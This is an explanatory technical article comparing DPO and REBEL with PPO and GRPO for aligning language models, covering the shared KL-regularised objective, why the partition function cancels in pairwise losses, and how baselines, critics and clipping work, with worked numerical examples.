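# Learning from preference pairs or from scores: DPO and REBEL compared with PPO and GRPO for aligning language models

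## The shared objective and the two families of methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), REBEL, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for aligning large language models, which means adjusting a model that already writes fluent text so that its answers become more helpful, accurate or safe. Before alignment, developers pre-train the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or stronger models. The model can then follow instructions, but Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that nobody can easily write down the one correct answer that would teach tone or harmlessness, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Alignment therefore uses judgements of finished answers.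 DPO and REBEL learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. PPO and GRPO score answers that the model generates during training and reinforce those that score well.

### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these token probabilities, in the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

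π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the product is tiny, so training code uses its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Alignment researchers call the language model the policy and write it as π. Each token can be treated as an action, or the entire answer can be treated as one action that earns one score.

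Developers can sample answers from a policy, and they can also compute the probability it assigns to any given text, even text it would almost never generate. DPO needs only the second operation during training, so it can learn from answers that another model wrote earlier.

### Reward models and verifiable rewards

A reward r(x, y) is a number that rates answer y to prompt x. It comes either from a learned model or from a check.

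A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons rather than scores because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

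The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, allows for that noise. It turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Developers fit a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over a dataset of preference pairs, each containing a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

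Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Training on that label pushes the reward for GPT-4's answer above the reward for the other, by an amount that depends on the rest of the data. The label doesn't fix the level of either reward, because adding 100 to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Pairs can therefore identify only differences between rewards, and a score of 4 from a model trained on them is hard to interpret without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

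A verifiable reward replaces the learned reward model with a check. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, lists the standard cases: comparing the answer with a known one in mathematics, and running a test suite for code. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The check can also return a fraction, such as the share of tests passed. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for such rewards on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. That holds for proofs, but a test suite is a weaker guarantee, since wrong code can pass if the tests miss the error. The survey also notes two drawbacks: a 0/1 reward gives no credit for a nearly correct solution, and creative writing and open-ended conversation have no reliable checker.

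### The KL-regularised objective

The same objective underlies all four methods, whichever kind of reward they use. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training should find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

averaged over prompts x from a dataset, with answers y from π itself. The reference policy π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which alignment starts.

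E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers. Maximizing it alone would push the policy to put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the *log-ratio* log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference. For a single answer, the objective is the reward minus β times the log-ratio. At β = 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has about 0.23 subtracted from its reward.

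Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. It preserves variety in the output. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text may be wrong. In their experiments the penalty also defined part of the task, because raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. The concern about reward-model error is weaker when an exact check supplies the reward, so work with verifiable rewards varies in whether it uses the penalty. *DéjàQ* includes it in the objective, while *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) starts from expected reward alone.

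The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of distance from the reference. If a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference, with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the probability at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 in its PPO runs and lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. Values of β are comparable only between runs whose rewards are on the same scale, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

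### Policy fitting and policy improvement

In theory, the objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by the partition function Z(x), a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) classifies alignment methods by whether they use this formula.

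*Policy fitting* methods train the policy to match the formula, which holds for every possible answer, so they can learn from answers from any source. DPO takes a preference pair and trains the policy to raise the log-ratio of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Its loss is the reward-model loss above with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. REBEL takes two answers with a reward for each and uses a squared-error loss to train the policy so that β times the difference between the log-ratios matches the difference between the rewards. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that repeats this procedure, each time with newly collected answers and the latest policy as the new reference.

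*Policy improvement* methods repeatedly sample answers from the policy and score them, without using the formula. They raise the probability of answers that score above a baseline and lower the probability of those that score below it. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the score. It makes several updates on each batch of answers, and clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that moving a token's probability too far does not improve the objective further. GRPO drops the critic, samples a group of answers to each prompt, and uses their average score as the baseline.

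REBEL fits this scheme less neatly than DPO because it is designed to improve the policy over repeated rounds. Matrenok and colleagues count it as policy fitting because its first round already fits the optimum relative to the starting model. Other writers call the DPO family "direct alignment algorithms" and reserve "RL" for PPO and GRPO. Those labels obscure that both groups of methods optimize a reinforcement learning objective.

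### From PPO to verifiable rewards

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human choices. On stylistic tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. OpenAI later used the same sequence of fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and this sequence became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

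DPO appeared in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted many variants of DPO.

In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to avoid the memory and computation needed for a critic about as large as the policy. It sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and scored them with a learned reward model, although GRPO is now often used with verifiable rewards. REBEL came the same year. Its developers thought it odd to train models with billions of parameters using an algorithm designed for small control networks.

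*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a later generation of the Tülu models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Its recipe used both families of methods, first DPO and then PPO with rewards from automatic checks. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the PPO stage raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. At 70 billion parameters the score stayed at 93.5%, probably because little room for improvement remained. In 2025 developers widely adopted RLVR to train models that reason at length before answering, typically with PPO or GRPO. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and LFM2, both from November 2025, among the models whose developers still used DPO. LFM2's developers ran it before a final round of RLVR.

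### Two axes: the signal and the source of the data

Researchers have historically combined two choices that are separate in principle. The first is which signal to use for each update. A *preference pair* records only which of two answers was preferred, a *reward difference* also records by how much, and a *pointwise score* rates a single answer. Preference pairs and reward differences are relative signals because each needs two answers to the same prompt.

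The other choice is the source of the answers. *Offline* training uses a fixed dataset, while *online* training generates answers as it runs. *On-policy* answers come from the current policy, and *off-policy* answers come from another model or an older version of the policy. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between when the answers are generated and which model generates them.

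The online/offline distinction does not always match the on-policy/off-policy one. The original DPO recipe samples its answers from the reference policy, which is also the starting policy. The dataset is therefore on-policy at the first update and becomes off-policy as the model changes, though training is offline throughout. The PPO runs in *Tulu 3* generated answers continuously but always trained on the second-latest batch, so they were online and slightly off-policy. The terms can also have different meanings in older papers. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" to mean collecting new human labels during training, and their "offline" runs still used PPO on newly sampled answers.

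The table places the methods on both axes. It includes Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new answers from the policy, and QRPO and DRO, two offline methods that fit the policy to pointwise scores.

| Signal | Offline (fixed dataset) | Online, at least partly off-policy | Online, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | DPO as usually run | DPO on "semi-online" data (LFM2) | Online DPO |
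| Reward difference | REBEL on a fixed dataset | REBEL with one new answer and one from another source | REBEL with two new answers |
| Pointwise score | QRPO, DRO | PPO on slightly old answers (*Tulu 3*) | PPO, GRPO |

The common comparison between offline DPO and online PPO changes both the training signal, from preference pairs to scores, and the source of the data, from a fixed dataset to newly generated answers. If PPO does better, the result alone cannot show whether the scores, the new answers, or both are responsible. The same problem arises when comparing offline DPO with the original, iterative REBEL.

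An experiment that changes only one factor is more informative. *DeepSeekMath* reports one such test of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. One version took the answers from the initial model, and the other took them from the current policy. Both used the same rule to judge correctness, so any difference in their results reflects the source of the answers.

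"Pointwise" describes only how the policy receives the signal. In standard RLHF, the reward model that scores PPO's answers has itself learned from preference pairs. So when researchers give DPO and PPO the same set of human comparisons, an advantage for PPO cannot come from richer labels. But when the score comes from a unit test or a known answer, it exists before anyone forms a pair, and converting it into pairs can discard information.

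For years, there were almost no offline, pointwise methods, because the normalizing constant Z(x) is unknown. It cancels when a method subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not when the method has only a single scored answer.

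## How DPO and REBEL remove the partition function

The partition function Z(x) appears when one solves the KL-regularised objective for its best policy, and DPO and REBEL both start from that solution.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x. The value of the objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Rafailov and colleagues move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). The objective becomes

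−β × E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The product π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) is positive for every answer that the reference policy can produce, but over all answers it rarely sums to one. Its sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing the product by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

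and writing the objective in terms of π* leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL( π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x) )

The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the policy is π*. So π* is the unique best policy for the prompt, and β log Z(x) is the maximum value of the objective.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Optimal log-ratio |
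|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.733, and dividing its entries by 1.733 gives the optimal probabilities. The reference policy scores 0.3 on the objective, which is its average reward. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of log 2 = 0.693, so it scores 0.307. The optimal policy scores log 1.733 = 0.550.

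The derivation assumes the policy can assign any probabilities to the answers. A real network computes the probabilities of every answer to every prompt from the same parameters, so training can only approximate π*.

### Why one scored answer is not enough

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives an equation for each answer:

β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

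The right-hand side is a target for β times the log-ratio. Matrenok and colleagues call it the calibrated target, and the obvious way to train towards it is a squared error:

( r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )²

This loss needs only one answer per prompt. The score is r(x, y), and the two models give the probabilities in the log-ratio. If Z(x) were known, we could train the policy on a dataset of single scored answers.

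Without Z(x), an answer's score doesn't even determine whether the answer should become more or less likely. In the example, B has a reward of 0 and its probability should fall from 0.3 to 0.173. If B's reward stays at 0 but A and C have rewards of −2, Z drops to 0.395 and B's probability should rise from 0.3 to 0.76. A training set that contains only B and its score of 0 is the same in both cases.

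Leaving Z(x) out of the loss doesn't help. The targets in the original example would then be the rewards themselves, 1, 0 and −1, and meeting them would require probabilities of 1.359, 0.3 and 0.074, but no probability can exceed one. Training would instead reach a compromise between the targets that depends on which answers are in the dataset.

### Why Z(x) is hard to estimate

The sum in Z(x) runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different texts of just 100 tokens, so nobody can add up the terms directly.

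Sampling looks more promising. The sum weights each exp(r/β) by the answer's reference probability, so Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference policy. Developers could therefore estimate it by sampling answers to the prompt, scoring them, and averaging the exponentials. Matrenok and colleagues point out that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards for the reference policy's answers to the prompt, not on the text of those answers.

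This works well in the three-answer example, where 1,000 samples would usually give Z(x) to within a few hundredths. The method fails when very good answers are rare and β is small. At β = 0.1, raising a reward by 1 multiplies its exponential by e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent answer once in a million samples, with a reward of 2, and every other answer has a reward of 0. The excellent answer contributes about 485 to Z(x), and the others together contribute about 1. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss the excellent answer, so the estimate of Z(x) would be 1 instead of about 486.

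Matrenok and colleagues work out the size of the error for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With n samples, the standard error of the estimate of β log Z(x) is approximately

β × √( (exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n )

provided that n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²). Only the ratio of σ to β matters for the error in log Z(x). To bring that error down to 0.1, the formula requires about 170 samples per prompt when σ equals β, 5,400 when σ is twice β, and 810,000 when it is three times β. For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the paper puts the number of samples needed for a usable estimate at about 10^40. The exponential in the formula, e^100, is actually closer to 3 × 10^43, but either number is far out of reach.

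This is because the average depends almost entirely on answers with rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference policy would produce roughly once in 10^23 samples. A realistic sample contains none of them, so the estimate is usually far too low. With rewards centred on zero, the true value of β log Z(x) is 5. The best of 1,000 samples typically has a reward of about 3.2, which puts the estimate near 2.6. An answer with a reward of 3 would then have a target of about +0.4 instead of the correct −2, so training would raise the probability of an answer that should become much rarer.

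The figure of 10^40 depends on the normal distribution's endless upper tail and is not a measurement of real reward models. Matrenok and colleagues argue that any distribution with a right tail has the same problem, but its severity depends on how far the tail extends. If the same distribution stopped at three standard deviations above the mean, about 67,000 samples would reduce the error in log Z(x) to 0.1. That is possible for one prompt, but a dataset of tens of thousands of prompts would take a great deal of compute because each prompt has its own Z(x).

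Z(x) is easier to estimate when the reward has only a few possible values. For a pass/fail check, Z(x) = 1 − p + p × exp(1/β), where p is the share of the reference policy's answers that pass. Developers can estimate p by sampling answers and counting the passes, but a small sample may contain no passing answer to a hard problem. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to avoid estimating Z(x). Later methods, such as DRO and QRPO, learn Z(x) or change the reward so that Z(x) has a known value.

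### The DPO loss

Write the equation for two answers to the same prompt and subtract one from the other:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

Both equations contain the same β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other cancels it. In the example, the rewards of A and B differ by 1, and so do their optimal log-ratios, 0.450 and −0.550. The two answers must share a prompt, because different prompts have different partition functions.

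Rafailov and colleagues substitute the right-hand side above for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of each human preference in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy. They then put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

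averaged over the dataset. The quantity inside σ is the *margin*. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is implicit here. The loss has no separate penalty term, and the constraint enters through β and the reference probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer A to B 73% of the time. Labels that favour A push the margin up, labels that favour B push it down, and the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which is the optimal policy's margin. DPO can therefore recover the size of a reward difference from how often raters disagree. When a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, because no opposing label pushes the margin back down.

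Each gradient step raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes weighted by β × σ(−margin). The σ factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little effect. At a margin of −1, where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, the factor is 0.73.

Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which also raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, but without the weight. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. The researchers attribute the failure to lowering the probability of rejected answers without any constraint.

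The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, compares each answer with those ranked below it, and Z(x) drops out of every comparison. The cancellation still requires at least two answers to the same prompt.

### The REBEL loss and algorithm

REBEL uses the same subtraction but keeps the numerical rewards. Instead of turning their difference into a probability of preference, Gao and colleagues fit it directly:

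L_REBEL = ( β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )²

The REBEL paper writes 1/η where this formula has β. At the start of training, the loss in the example is 1 for the pair A and B and 4 for the pair A and C, whose rewards differ by 2. Both losses reach zero at the optimal policy.

For a given pair, the REBEL and DPO gradients have the same direction and differ only in weight, since both change the difference between the two log probabilities. REBEL's weight is proportional to the reward difference minus the current margin, so it shrinks to zero when the margin reaches its target and changes sign if the margin overshoots, whereas DPO's weight for a labelled pair is always positive.

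In the iterative algorithm that Gao and colleagues published, each round has four steps:

1. Sample prompts, and generate an answer to each from the current policy.
2. Obtain another answer to each prompt from a *base distribution*, which can be a fixed dataset or the current policy itself.
3. Score both answers and minimise the squared loss, using the current policy as the reference.
4. Make the trained policy the current one and begin the next round.

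In the main REBEL experiments, both answers came from the current policy, so the original method is closer to PPO than to DPO in where it gets its data. Calling REBEL an offline method follows Matrenok and colleagues, who keep the reference fixed and apply the loss to existing answers.

One of the original experiments comes close to that usage. Gao and colleagues generated five answers from the starting model to every prompt in a dataset, kept the best and worst according to a reward model, and trained REBEL on all the resulting pairs before sampling again. They trained DPO on the same pairs as in REBEL's first round. DPO used only which answer had scored higher, while REBEL also used the difference between the scores.

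Repeating the rounds changes the optimization problem as well as the data. Matrenok and colleagues show that if each round uses the previous optimum as its reference, N exact rounds at a given β lead to the same policy as one round at β/N from the original reference. In the three-answer example, the first round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The second gives 0.919, 0.075 and 0.007, which is the optimum for β = 0.5 with the original reference. Further rounds would move almost all the probability to A. Iterative REBEL limits how far the policy moves in each round but has no fixed penalty for its total distance from the starting model.

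Gao and colleagues chose the moving reference partly because it allows stronger guarantees. If the policy fits the reward difference exactly for every pair, each round reaches the optimum relative to the current policy, and expected reward never falls between rounds. They consider an exact fit everywhere an extremely strong condition, so they also prove a result that requires only a small average error on the sampled pairs. In that case, at least one round's policy comes close in expected reward to any policy whose answers the base distribution covers. The guarantee is weaker if the comparison policy often gives answers that are rare in the base distribution.

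The REBEL paper also connects the method to the natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method from which PPO descends. Replacing the log-ratios in the loss with linear approximations around the current policy, then solving the regression, gives a natural policy gradient update. This update uses each answer's reward minus the other answer's reward, so the paired answer serves as a baseline as well as cancelling Z(x).

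### Why the level of the rewards does not matter

Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example gives A, B and C scores of 6, 5 and 4. This multiplies every exponential by e^5, about 148.4, so Z grows by the same factor, from 1.733 to 257.2. The factor cancels in the division, so the optimal probabilities are still 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. A's optimal log-ratio is 6 − log 257.2 = 6 − 5.550 = 0.450, as before.

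Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shift can differ between prompts but must be the same for all answers to one prompt. Adding 5 to A's reward alone would change the optimal policy, and so would doubling all the rewards.

The differences between rewards are therefore enough to determine the optimum. In the example, A's log-ratio must be 1 higher than B's, and B's must be 1 higher than C's. With the reference probabilities from the table, this makes A 4.53 times as likely as B, and B 4.08 times as likely as C. Only one set of probabilities with these ratios sums to one, and it is the optimal policy. A language model's probabilities sum to one by construction, so fitting all the differences gives the optimal policy without calculating Z(x).

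Multiplying the finished policy's log-ratios by β gives a set of rewards, 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550, which are the original rewards minus 0.550. Their partition function is exactly 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every set of rewards has exactly one shifted version with this property, provided the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability. DPO can therefore write the reward as β times a log-ratio and still represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

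The same constant also matters in methods such as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues explain that subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward does not change the best policy, but without some such correction the updates can be noisy enough to make training unstable. PPO usually learns an approximation to this correction.

Matrenok and colleagues argue that absolute rewards contain strictly more information than relative ones. This is true of the data, since two scores cannot be recovered from their difference. However, subtraction only removes any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and the optimal policy does not depend on that constant. DPO and REBEL "cannot use absolute rewards" in the narrower sense that their losses cannot be computed from a single answer and its score.

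The narrower limit still matters because real datasets contain only a few of the possible answers to each prompt. If the data contain only A and B, their rewards fix only the difference between the two log-ratios, which must be 1. Any policy that makes A 4.53 times as likely as B satisfies this, whatever probability it gives to C. Knowing that Z = 1.733 would fix the log-ratios separately, at 0.450 and −0.550, and leave C with its correct probability of 0.042. Z(x) provides this extra information because it depends on the rewards of all the answers, including C.

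## How PPO and GRPO learn from single scored answers

PPO and GRPO adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. Estimating that direction requires only answers sampled from the policy and a score for each. Neither method uses the formula for the optimum, so neither has a target that contains Z(x).

### From a score to an update

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Its gradient is the change in parameters that raises it fastest. The sum has far too many terms to compute, but Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show how a standard identity, ∇π = π ∇log π, turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own answers:

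∇E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The simplest algorithm based on this equation is REINFORCE, from 1992. It samples an answer, multiplies the gradient of the answer's log probability by its score, and adds a small multiple of the result to the parameters.

REINFORCE's updates point in the right direction on average, but the update from a single sample can be extremely noisy. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose we add 100 to each reward, so the rewards become 101, 100 and 99. Suppose also that the model stores one adjustable number for each answer, its *logit*, and makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The table shows the push on A's logit from each possible sample.

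| Sampled answer | Probability | Push on A's logit from the raw reward | Push after subtracting 100.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +50.5 | +0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | −50.0 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | −49.5 | +0.65 |
| Average | | +0.35 | +0.35 |

With raw rewards, pushes of about 50 in opposite directions almost cancel, so estimating their average of 0.35 takes a great many samples. Subtracting the mean reward of 100.3 keeps the average the same and removes almost all the noise. The number subtracted is the *baseline*, and the reward minus the baseline is the answer's *advantage*.

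The average update stays the same whatever the baseline, provided the baseline depends only on the prompt. Shen and colleagues prove this in one line. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own answers is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying it by any baseline still gives zero. A poor baseline therefore only makes the updates noisier.

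This is why PPO and GRPO don't need Z(x). With the original rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the policy's average reward is 0.3, so B's advantage is −0.3 and its probability should fall. If A and C instead have rewards of −2, the average is −1.4, so B's advantage is +1.4 and its probability should rise. A single score doesn't determine an answer's target, but the baseline resolves this ambiguity and can be estimated from a sample of answers.

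The same scheme can include the KL penalty by subtracting β times each answer's log-ratio from its reward. At the optimal policy in the example, with β = 1, the penalised rewards of A, B and C are all 0.550, which equals β log Z(x). Every advantage is therefore zero, and so is the expected update. Training thus brings the policy's average penalised reward to β log Z(x) without computing that value beforehand.

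### One training step of PPO

In language model training, a PPO step usually runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the training code stores the probability of every token.
2. A reward model or a check scores each finished answer. The code adds this score to the last token's reward and subtracts β times the token's log-ratio at every token.
3. The critic predicts the reward still to come at each point in the answer. The code uses these predictions to calculate an advantage for every token.
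4. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch, updating the policy with the advantages and training the critic to predict the rewards more accurately.

The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target based on the rewards that followed. The critic's prediction before the first token is a baseline for the whole answer, and its later predictions let PPO give different tokens different credit.

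Suppose an answer has three tokens and a final score of 1, and ignore the KL penalty. The critic predicts a score of 0.3 before the first token, 0.4 after it and 0.9 after the second. Subtracting each prediction from the final score gives the tokens advantages of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. Alternatively, each prediction can be subtracted from the next one, or from the final score for the last token. This gives advantages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so most of the credit goes to the second token, which raised the prediction most.

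Estimating a token's effect from the final score is unbiased but noisy, because every later token also affects the score. Estimating it from the change in the critic's prediction is less noisy but carries over the critic's errors. PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which has a parameter λ that moves between the two, from the change alone at λ = 0 to the final score at λ = 1.

For the policy, Schulman and colleagues maximise the average over tokens of

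min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where Aₜ is the token's advantage and ρₜ is its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. They suggest ε = 0.2.

If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen from 0.10 to 0.07, the objective uses the true ratio of 0.7 instead of the clipped 0.8, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

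Without such a limit, reusing a batch can ruin a policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty on each update scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, largely because it did far worse than a random policy on one task. These were small control networks, so the results are weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model.

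### One training step of GRPO

GRPO keeps the ratio and the clipping but replaces the critic with a group of G answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy tries a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false start in the correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss, so the advantages depend only on the scores.

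GRPO's original formula averages first over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers in the group, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that common software packages now average over all the group's tokens at once, a change introduced with DAPO, a later variant. It also points out that if the trainer makes only one update per batch, the ratio stays at 1 and clipping can be ignored.

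The group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the score of the answer being evaluated. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this does no harm. In a group of G answers, an answer's score minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between its score and the mean score of the other answers, which is a valid baseline. With four answers the factor is 3/4, which a slightly larger learning rate would offset. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, discussed below.

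### Why the baseline fails on another model's answers

The proof that the baseline averages out works only if the answers come from the policy itself. When another model wrote the answers, the average of ∇log π is generally not zero, so a wrong baseline changes the expected update as well as its noise. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DRO, makes this contrast explicit.

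Suppose answers A, B and C all have a reward of 1. No answer is better than another, so the correct expected update is zero. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the training answers come from a dataset in which their frequencies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Without a baseline, the expected push is −0.3 on A's logit, 0 on B's and +0.3 on C's. Training would make C more likely only because it is more common in the dataset than under the policy. A baseline of 1 removes this error, and a baseline of 2 reverses it, making C less likely. If the answers were sampled from the policy, the expected push would be zero without a baseline and with either of these baselines.

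An offline method that learns from single scores therefore needs an accurate baseline for each prompt, so it faces the problem of Z(x) again. When the answers come from the current policy, an error in the baseline itself only adds noise to the updates. A poor critic can still bias PPO's updates if PPO uses changes in the critic's predictions to assign credit to tokens, and GRPO's expected update depends on the group size because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

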